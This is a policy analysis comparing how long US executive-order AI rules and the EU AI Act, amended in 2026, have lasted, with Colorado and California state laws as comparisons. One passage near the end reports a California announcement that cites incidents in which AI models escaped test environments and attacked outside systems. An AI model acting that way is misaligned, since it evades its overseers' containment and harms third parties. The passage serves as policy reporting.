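| Developers' duty to report on the most capable models | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Power to demand information from companies | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Available, but most of the Act expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it |
| Government testing of models | Commerce's agreements with developers | Continues at CAISI, voluntary |
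| Early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Order 14409 | Voluntary, under an unpublished framework |
| Minimum practices for federal AI | Two Acts of Congress and presidential orders | Binding on agencies under M-25-21, without disparity tests, notice or a human alternative |
| Public inventories of federal AI | Advancing American AI Act | Required until December 2027 |
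| Guidance on contractors' hiring software | Mainly Order 11246 | Lost its main basis in January 2025 |
| Guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | Fair Housing Act | Act in force, but agencies have orders to give disparate-impact cases low priority |
| Rule on decision tools in patient care | Affordable Care Act, section 1557 | Unaffected by the revocation |
| Disparate-impact claims over hiring software | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Open to private plaintiffs, with little federal help |

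## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is the AI Act's main test so far. An omnibus is a law that amends several others, and this one also changes the EU's rules on aviation and machinery. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems would have started, and postponed those duties until December 2027 or later. It did not change the dates of the duties for general-purpose models.

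### Why the Commission reopened the Act

The official reason was that companies and governments were not ready. The standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers were meant to follow, and several national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. According to the amendment, these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. In early 2026, a company selling hiring software would have had to work out for itself what counted as "sufficiently representative" data, and some countries had no authority it could ask.

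The Commission also wanted to cut regulation in general. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) connects the proposal with Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, in which he argued that excessive regulation put EU companies at a disadvantage to their rivals. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI amendment belongs to one of ten omnibus packages that the Commission has put forward since February 2025, on subjects from chemicals to defence.

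In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. In the Commission's consultation that autumn, several business groups asked for the high-risk duties to start later, while non-profit organisations and members of the public disputed the need for a delay. Niestadt reports that small companies mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

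The US government applied pressure too. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation in a speech in Paris in February 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) calls it an overstatement to attribute the proposal to a "Washington effect". The content of the amendment supports that view. The Commission did not propose to delay the duties that fall most heavily on American AI developers, which are those for the most capable models.

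The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. Its own guidelines call for an assessment when a proposal will have major effects or when the Commission has a choice between policies. A delay of up to 16 months to most of the Act's protections against discrimination seems to meet both conditions.

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from the new timetable. Both figures are probably too high for the law as adopted, because Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of the staff duty, and a delay mostly postpones costs rather than removing them.

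### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. The Council agreed on its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

Negotiators then failed to reach an expected agreement in late April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they disagreed about AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Both sides had little time, because without a new law the original high-risk duties would have started on 2 August. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that they reached a deal on 7 May, after nine hours in the third round of talks.

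Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen since March, but most of the members who did not vote for it abstained instead of opposing it. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July. The original Act had taken more than three years from proposal to publication.

### What Parliament and the Council changed

Niestadt (2026) compares the three institutions' positions in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. On several points, Parliament and the Council restored protections that the Commission had wanted to remove or loosen.

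| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | 6 months (stand-alone systems) or 12 months (products) after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are available, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Listed systems that developers consider not high-risk | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
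| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Open to more companies, under a looser test | Open to more companies, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| Staff knowledge of AI | The Commission and governments promote it | Companies must support it, with help from the Commission and governments |
| AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |

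Under the Commission's formula, the high-risk duties could have started before December 2027 if the standards had been ready. Companies might then have had only six months' notice. The fixed dates give them certainty but rule out an earlier start.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, had asked for exactly these two dates. Parliament and the Council both gave legal certainty as their reason, so the outcome does not prove that CCIA Europe persuaded anyone. Lobbyists lost on other points. CCIA Europe wanted more time for marking AI-generated content, but lawmakers gave companies less time than the Commission had proposed. European telecoms groups wanted the high-risk duties to start only a year after the standards were in place.

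The dispute over products ended in a compromise. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission can limit particular duties under the Act where another safety law already gives the same protection.

### The dates that now apply

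| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
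| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the original Article 113, which sets the dates when the Act's provisions begin to apply. Point (b) sets the date for the chapter on general-purpose models. The amendment rewrites points (a) and (c) but leaves point (b) unchanged.

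Most of the delay therefore applied to the rights half of the Act, but some of the postponed duties concern physical safety, such as those for AI that controls a lift. Some rights provisions kept their dates, including the original bans and the chatbot rule. Clancy (2026) points out in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks still had to tell customers about their chatbots from August 2026, although they got 16 more months to comply with the rules on credit scoring.

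Other rights provisions are in force but have little effect. Article 86, the right to an explanation, was not postponed, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A job applicant who asked an employer for an explanation under Article 86 in December 2026 would probably have no case.

### Systems that may never have to comply

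For some systems the delay could last much longer than 16 months. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 text set the cut-off for this exemption in August 2026. The amendment moves it to the new starting dates, so systems first sold in the meantime are also exempt.

According to the amendment's recitals, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A software company that sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain in October 2027 could therefore still sell the unchanged tool to new employers in 2029 without examining the tool's data for bias under the Act. The employers would also be exempt, including from the duty to tell applicants about the tool.

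The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's bans and ordinary discrimination law apply to every system. Companies update hiring software often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption. But the rule gives developers a reason to release products before December 2027 and then describe later changes as minor.

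### Staff training and registration

The 2024 text required companies that develop or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Under the new Article 4, they only have to "take measures to support" AI literacy and do not have to guarantee any particular level. A company that offers a short course has probably done enough, even if its recruiters still don't understand what an AI tool's scores mean. From December 2027, employers that use high-risk tools will also have to assign properly trained people to oversee them, so the change matters most for AI outside the high-risk list.

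The seemingly small change to registration removes useful information. The Commission had proposed that developers who exempt a listed system from the high-risk duties should no longer have to register it. The EU's two data-protection bodies, a group of non-profit organisations and the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, all objected. The final law keeps registration, as CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

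However, the amendment deletes two items from the registration form: the developer's short summary of why its system is not high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available. A journalist or equality body will be able to see which exemption a developer has claimed, but not why. National authorities can still demand the full assessment if something makes them suspicious.

### A ban prompted by a chatbot

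The new ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe links it to the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which users had prompted to undress real people in photographs. Spain proposed a ban in the Council. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the amendment.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. It does not cover cartoons or physically impossible depictions of adults.

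Lawmakers had to decide how far to hold developers responsible for what users do with a general tool. An app designed to undress people without their consent is illegal in itself. A general image generator is illegal only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and its developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Users break the ban only if they intend to make the material.

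This standard covers mainstream chatbots as well as specialised apps, so the ban is a real extension of the Act. The standard also leaves room for argument about which safeguards are adequate. Under the recitals, these safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse. A developer that breaks the ban faces the Act's highest fines.

### More data for finding bias

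The 2024 text let only developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models.

The supermarket chain in the earlier example may now use such data to check whether its cut-off score excludes people of a particular ethnic origin. The developer of a general-purpose model can run similar checks on the model itself. Both must meet the same conditions as developers of high-risk systems.

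Article 4a permits these checks but does not require them, so a company that does not want to know the results can leave its systems untested. The permission also reduces privacy. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending it to all AI systems, and the data-protection bodies asked for strict limits. Parliament and the Council met much of this concern by restoring the words "strictly necessary".

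A less prominent change deals with bias that comes from an underlying model. The Act already required suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's developer on the information and technical access the developer needs. The amendment adds AI models to the list of components and allows fines for breaches. From December 2027, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model will therefore have a stronger claim to the information it needs to trace a bias.

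### Equality bodies and the AI Office

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other rights authorities must now ask the national market surveillance authority for companies' documents. That authority must obtain the documents from the company if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. The amendment also requires the authorities to help each other.

A small equality body may benefit, because a company is less likely to ignore the authority that can fine it. The new wording also no longer limits requests to high-risk uses, and it covers "any information or documentation". But the equality body now depends on an authority that may be slow or, in some countries, not yet fully set up. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to approach a company directly. There is also less to request for now, because developers of high-risk systems do not have to produce most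 of their documents until December 2027.

The AI Office gained more from the amendment than any other authority. It alone now supervises AI systems that the developer of a general-purpose model, or another company in its group, builds on that model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the Office would supervise it, whereas a national authority would supervise a start-up's tool based on the same model. National authorities keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and systems that police or border authorities provide.

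For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Companies under its supervision can be fined for breaching any part of the Act, including parts for which national fines are less certain.

These powers could help protect rights, because many people use AI through products that the largest developers run themselves. For example, the Office would enforce Grok's compliance with the new ban. But a national authority that suspects such a product discriminates can no longer act alone. It must send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will take the case. Under the amendment, the Office is to receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

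### Did the amendment reduce protection?

The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) welcomes the deal to amend the AI Act, describing it as making the Act easier to implement while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. On this view, the high-risk duties are almost unchanged and will work better once companies have standards to follow and authorities to answer to.

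Critics consider the delay itself a loss of rights. Before the proposal appeared, civil-society organisations and trade unions had urged the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the Act. Euronews (2025) quoted Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a non-profit, who warned that people could be refused loans because of biased AI and not know it. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* calls the amendment a "so-called" effort at simplification and stresses that the Act covers systems that decide on jobs and essential support.

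Euronews also wrote that the proposal would let AI use previously restricted data to decide who gets financial services. Article 4a of the final AI amendment is narrower. It allows the use of sensitive data only to detect and correct bias, so it gives an insurer no permission to set prices according to a customer's predicted health.

The critics are right about the delay, though. Someone rejected by a biased tool in 2027 will not benefit from a test that its developer does not have to run until 2028. The Commission's best reply is that the duties would have achieved little in August 2026 without standards or working authorities. That is partly true, but the duties would still have been binding, and careful companies would have followed them. National governments were also partly responsible for the problem. They appoint the authorities, and several were late in doing so. Their ministers in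 the Council then approved a postponement that the law justifies partly by that lateness.

Some critics wanted the amendment to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. She and the rights groups disagree about what the Act should require, but her description of the amendment is consistent with the Commission's claim that the main duties remain in place.

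### Changes still to come

On the same day, the Commission proposed a second omnibus on data and cybersecurity. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the wider package, which would also amend the General Data Protection Regulation and the rules on cookies. Parliament was still working on the data proposal when it voted on the AI amendment in March 2026. The outcome matters for the fundamental-rights side of the AI Act because, until December 2027, data-protection law is one of people's main protections against automated decisions.

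The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all EU digital laws, in what it calls a fitness check. The public consultation closed on 11 March 2026, and the review could lead to further proposals.

The Commission can make smaller changes without a new law. By 2 August 2027 it must specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products with their own safety rules. The limits may not lower the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block them. European doctors' representatives worry that changes to the law on medical devices could exempt AI in those devices from the Act's high-risk safeguards.

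Late standards remain the greatest risk to the new timetable. The duties for stand-alone systems will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless the Act is amended again. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for delay that succeeded in 2026.

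## Explanations for the difference in durability

Trump ended Biden's order in a day, while the AI Act is still in force. Their different legal forms explain much of this difference in durability. Legal form does not explain why Parliament and the Council postponed most of the Act's duties on rights but left its duties for general-purpose models unchanged. Nor does it explain why Trump later restored some oversight of the most capable models without any matching civil-rights measures.

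Three other measures help test the possible explanations. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt only with discrimination, and California's SB 53, from 2025, deals only with the most capable models. The two state laws show how each aim fared without the other, and because both were ordinary statutes, neither depended on a president's signature. These are still very few cases, and most of the explanations overlap.

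### One signature against three institutions

Trump could revoke the order on his own, whereas changing the Act required a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council. Although all three institutions wanted a delay, the amendment took eight months, during which the legislators restored several protections.

The weakness of executive orders also limits what Trump can do about state AI laws. William Fry's *The executive order that proved Brussels right* points out that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed. Trump's order of December 2025 could not cancel the state laws, so it relied on lawsuits and threats to funding.

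Colorado is the clearest evidence that legal form does not fully explain durability. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law in 2024, and on 14 May 2026 he signed another that repealed and replaced it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement passed both chambers with an overwhelming majority. Legislative procedure delayed the change but did not prevent it once most legislators agreed. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, recounts failed attempts to amend the law in 2025.

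The EU procedure protects only laws that the legislators have adopted, so it did not protect the Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive would have let a person with a plausible claim ask a court, even before suing, to make a company disclose technical documents. A rejected job applicant might have used this rule to obtain a developer's test results. The court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm, once the claimant had proved the rest of the case.

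The proposed AI liability directive had too little support. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that the internal-market committee called it premature and unnecessary, and asked the committee in charge to recommend rejection. The national governments had held only preliminary discussions. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October that year.

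The need for broad agreement therefore protected the AI Act but helped to defeat the directive. The Commission could also withdraw its proposal on its own, which is more like a president revoking an order than a legislature amending a law. Parliament or the Council could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but Verfassungsblog predicted that they would lose if the Commission gave adequate reasons. The AI Act might have been just as vulnerable to withdrawal in 2025 if its negotiators had not finished the year before.

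Nizza attributes the difference in legal form between the EU's statute and the American orders to two legal traditions, one that sets binding rules in advance and one that leaves officials to respond later. This is less convincing because legislators in Colorado and California also wrote binding rules in advance. Congress's failure to pass a general AI law better explains why Biden chose an order.

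### What Congress had required

If statutes protect policies from a new president, the parts of Biden's order that also rested on statutes should have lasted better, and most of them did. The rules for the government's own AI and the health department's rule on patient care were both based on statutes and remained in force after the order ended, though the rules for government AI became weaker. The guidance on contractors' hiring software, which rested mainly on another executive order, soon lost its basis.

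The reporting duty for the most capable models is the exception. It ended with the order, even though the Defense Production Act was still in force, because that statute allows a president to demand information from companies but does not require a president to do so. The AI in Government Act, however, required OMB to issue its memorandum. A new president can lawfully stop using an optional power but cannot so easily ignore an instruction from Congress.

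Durability also depends on how precise the legislature's instruction is. Congress had not prescribed a test for discrimination in federal AI, so OMB could drop the comparison between demographic groups. Congress was much more precise about disparate impact in employment, and job applicants can still sue on that basis despite Trump's order against such cases.

Some of these rules might have survived even without the statutes. Trump had signed his own order on trustworthy government AI in December 2020, so he had reasons to keep safeguards for federal agencies. It's hard to tell how much his preferences and the statutes each contributed to the rules' survival.

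Some members of Congress now want to give existing federal AI programmes a firmer basis by writing them into law. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bipartisan House draft would do this and would also override state AI laws for three years. The draft could therefore remove protections in the states while protecting federal programmes.

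### The Charter and the Equal Protection Clause

The Charter of Fundamental Rights gives EU legislators a constitutional reason to protect people from AI. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the EU cites eight Charter articles, including those on dignity, non-discrimination and the rights of the child, in support of the new ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Charter can also help companies. In the same recitals, the EU accepts that the ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explains why the restriction is proportionate.

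In the United States, the federal government has used the Constitution to challenge a state law against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's December order.

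Colorado could have met the complaint about diversity by deleting the exemption. The complaint about disparate impact has much broader implications, because federal employment and housing laws also make companies liable for some disparities they did not intend. A court that accepted the argument would have to explain why those laws were still valid.

No court ruled on either complaint before the repeal. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April, after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general filed a joint motion. Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later. The lawsuit added to the pressure on Colorado, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, long before xAI sued.

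An American law that protects rights without relying on disparate impact has done better in court. Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" photographs of real people, and xAI sued to block the ban. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the state "steeply". The judge also held it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months to sue. The ruling only denied a preliminary injunction, so xAI could still win the case. But it suggests that the constitutional difficulty in the United States lies more with disparate impact than with rights in general.

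The Charter has not reliably protected the EU's AI rules either. It guarantees an effective remedy and prohibits discrimination, yet the Commission withdrew the Liability Directive and the legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The legislators insisted that their amendment would not reduce the protection the Act seeks to achieve. The Charter probably makes it harder to abolish such duties openly, but it does not set a date for them to start.

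### Policy can change without a change of government

American policy can reverse on inauguration day because the president alone controls executive orders. EU institutions change more gradually because voters elect a new Parliament every five years, while the national governments in the Council change at different times. Trump's election best explains when the order ended.

A change of leadership explains much less about the other laws. The same leaders stayed in office, but their judgement of what companies could manage had changed. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025. In Colorado, Polis signed both the 2024 law and its replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* quotes Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original law, as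 saying the effort "was always about not hurting AI".

Policy on the most capable models also changed while the same leaders were in office. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, signed a milder one in 2025 and is now seeking stronger powers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and signed his own order on dangerous models 17 months later.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and that this could lead to a federal standard. But Trump will still be president and can veto bills, and a Democratic Congress cannot restore an executive order by itself.

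### Companies, costs and a single rulebook

Companies may defend a law once they have paid to comply with it. A developer that has documented its models and hired compliance staff gains less from repeal than a rival that has done nothing. Governments also have a reason to keep the AI Act, because without it each member state could write its own rules and divide the EU market.

The demands of European business partly fit this account. In July 2025 the heads of large companies asked for a two-year pause, not repeal. But a pause is a strange request from companies that want to protect what they have already spent. Testing the argument properly would require knowing how much different companies had spent by 2026 and whether those that spent most opposed the delay.

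Businesses' interest in a single rulebook is easier to see, but it does not always protect people. William Fry argues that AI's cross-border nature pushes governments towards central rules, and finds the same complaint about fragmented markets in Trump's December order, which refers to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The EU's uniform rules set protections that member states cannot weaken, whereas Trump wants a national policy that limits what states can require. In the US, the same business interest therefore threatens the laws in Colorado and California.

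It also counted against the Liability Directive. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules. Member states can differ in how they turn a directive into national law. But withdrawing this one left the existing differences between national liability laws in place. Verfassungsblog argues more persuasively that the directive would have changed only procedure, so companies would still have needed lawyers in each country, and that its withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses.

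The number of companies affected may matter more than what they have already spent. The experts who wrote the EU's safety and security chapter for the most capable models had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The high-risk duties reach employers, banks and hospitals across the economy, as well as their software suppliers, which creates many more opponents. Small businesses can also make a sympathetic case that they cannot afford to comply.

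Colorado's experience since the repeal supports this, because even the narrower replacement law faced organised pressure for delay. In October 2026 the state's attorney general published draft rules for the law and kept its start date of 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked that the duties start at least a year after the final rules. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber objected that this promise would not bind future decisions.

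### Duties that have not started

Legislators can postpone a duty more easily before it applies, because nobody loses a protection they have already used and companies have not finished paying to comply. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that Colorado's 2024 law, which was due to start on 30 June 2026, will never take effect. The EU amendment also came before most high-risk duties had started. By contrast, the Act's original bans and its duties for general-purpose models already applied when the Commission proposed the amendment, and the legislators kept them.

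Early application does not guarantee that a policy will last. The EU's AI literacy duty had applied to companies since February 2025, but legislators still weakened it, citing in particular the burden on smaller enterprises. When Trump revoked the US order, Commerce had already surveyed AI developers, and federal agencies already had to follow the minimum practices.

Timing also results partly from the other factors. A duty that affects thousands of organisations takes longer to prepare, which gives opponents more time to ask for a delay.

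Legislators have therefore so far kept most of the Act's rights duties, but nobody has had to comply with them yet. Keeping them will be harder from December 2027, when companies will have to examine their data, test their systems and pay for both.

### Colorado and California, one aim each

The two state laws are the closest available comparison between the aims:

| | Colorado's 2024 law | California's SB 53 |
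|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions | Reduce catastrophic risks from the most capable models |
| Companies covered | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models, with the strictest duties for the largest |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care, manage risks, assess impacts and notify people | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |
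| Position in December 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | In force, with proposals to strengthen it |

The laws differ less than the table suggests, because Colorado kept some protections. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the replacement law requires an employer to tell people before it uses AI that materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain it and the AI's part in it. The applicant can have inaccurate data corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a review by a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

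If the law starts on schedule, rejected applicants in Colorado will have these rights 11 months before the EU's right to an explanation has much effect. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation. People cannot sue under it, although they can still use the state's existing discrimination laws.

Colorado removed the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination in advance. OMB kept human review for federal AI but dropped the comparison between demographic groups. Both removed the part most closely tied to disparate impact. The dispute over that doctrine therefore seems to explain the American removals better than the EU's decision to delay its duties.

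California also chose a milder law over a stricter one. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which Mintz (2025) attributes to concerns about the bill's broad scope and strict enforcement, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. Its successor, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. It sets a deadline of 15 days for reporting critical incidents, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Winshell reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025).

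Neither state therefore kept a strict law, whatever the law's aim. California's law may have lasted partly because its drafters had already made the compromises that Colorado made later.

Later developments are harder to explain by strictness alone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois among the states with laws on the most capable models, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two. California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

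California went further on 18 November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Two years earlier, Newsom had rejected a bill with a shutdown requirement. These are only recommendations, and Moses notes that the federal task force on state AI laws is targeting California too.

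The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Such incidents may explain the change better than the law's aim does. Public incidents can also strengthen protections for rights, as when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images helped to produce a new EU ban. Discrimination in hiring rarely leads to a public incident, because rejected applicants seldom notice it.

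### Did joining the two aims help?

Addressing fundamental rights and systemic risk in one law can widen support for it. In the dispute over the EU's Code of Practice, two organisations that work mainly on advanced AI joined rights groups in signing a letter that asked for stronger treatment of fundamental rights. The shared law gave them a reason to work together. It is less clear that the alliance changed the outcome, since discrimination did not return to the list of risks that developers must always assess.

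A combined text also gives opponents more to attack. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The complaint about left-wing ideas fits the civil-rights directives better than a survey of computing power, but Trump revoked both. Hostility to rules on bias has also continued after their repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

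The reporting duty would probably have been revoked even if it had been in a separate order. Trump revoked many of Biden's orders on the same day, and some Republicans had also objected to using the Defense Production Act for AI. However, Trump later restored some oversight of the most capable models without the rights provisions, which suggests that combining the two may have made the reporting duty less durable.

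In the EU, combining fundamental rights and systemic risk in one instrument put the Act at most risk before it became law. The late dispute over foundation models in 2023 nearly blocked the whole bill, including the protections for job applicants that had been in it from the start. Once the Act was in force, its separate chapters and start dates let legislators postpone the high-risk duties without reopening those for general-purpose models. It is only speculation that the combination may still have helped the rights duties by making the Act too important to repeal.

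Almada and Petit's warning about combining product safety with fundamental rights concerns how well the Act would work. It does not show whether the Act would last, because a badly designed law can last for decades. Showing that the combination won or lost political support would take other evidence, such as accounts from negotiators who would have rejected a bill with only one of the aims.

State legislation offers only rough evidence on whether measures last longer when they address fundamental rights and systemic risk separately. Two measures that each addressed only one of these aims still failed. Colorado repealed a discrimination law that had no rules for the most capable models, and California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on those models that did not address discrimination.
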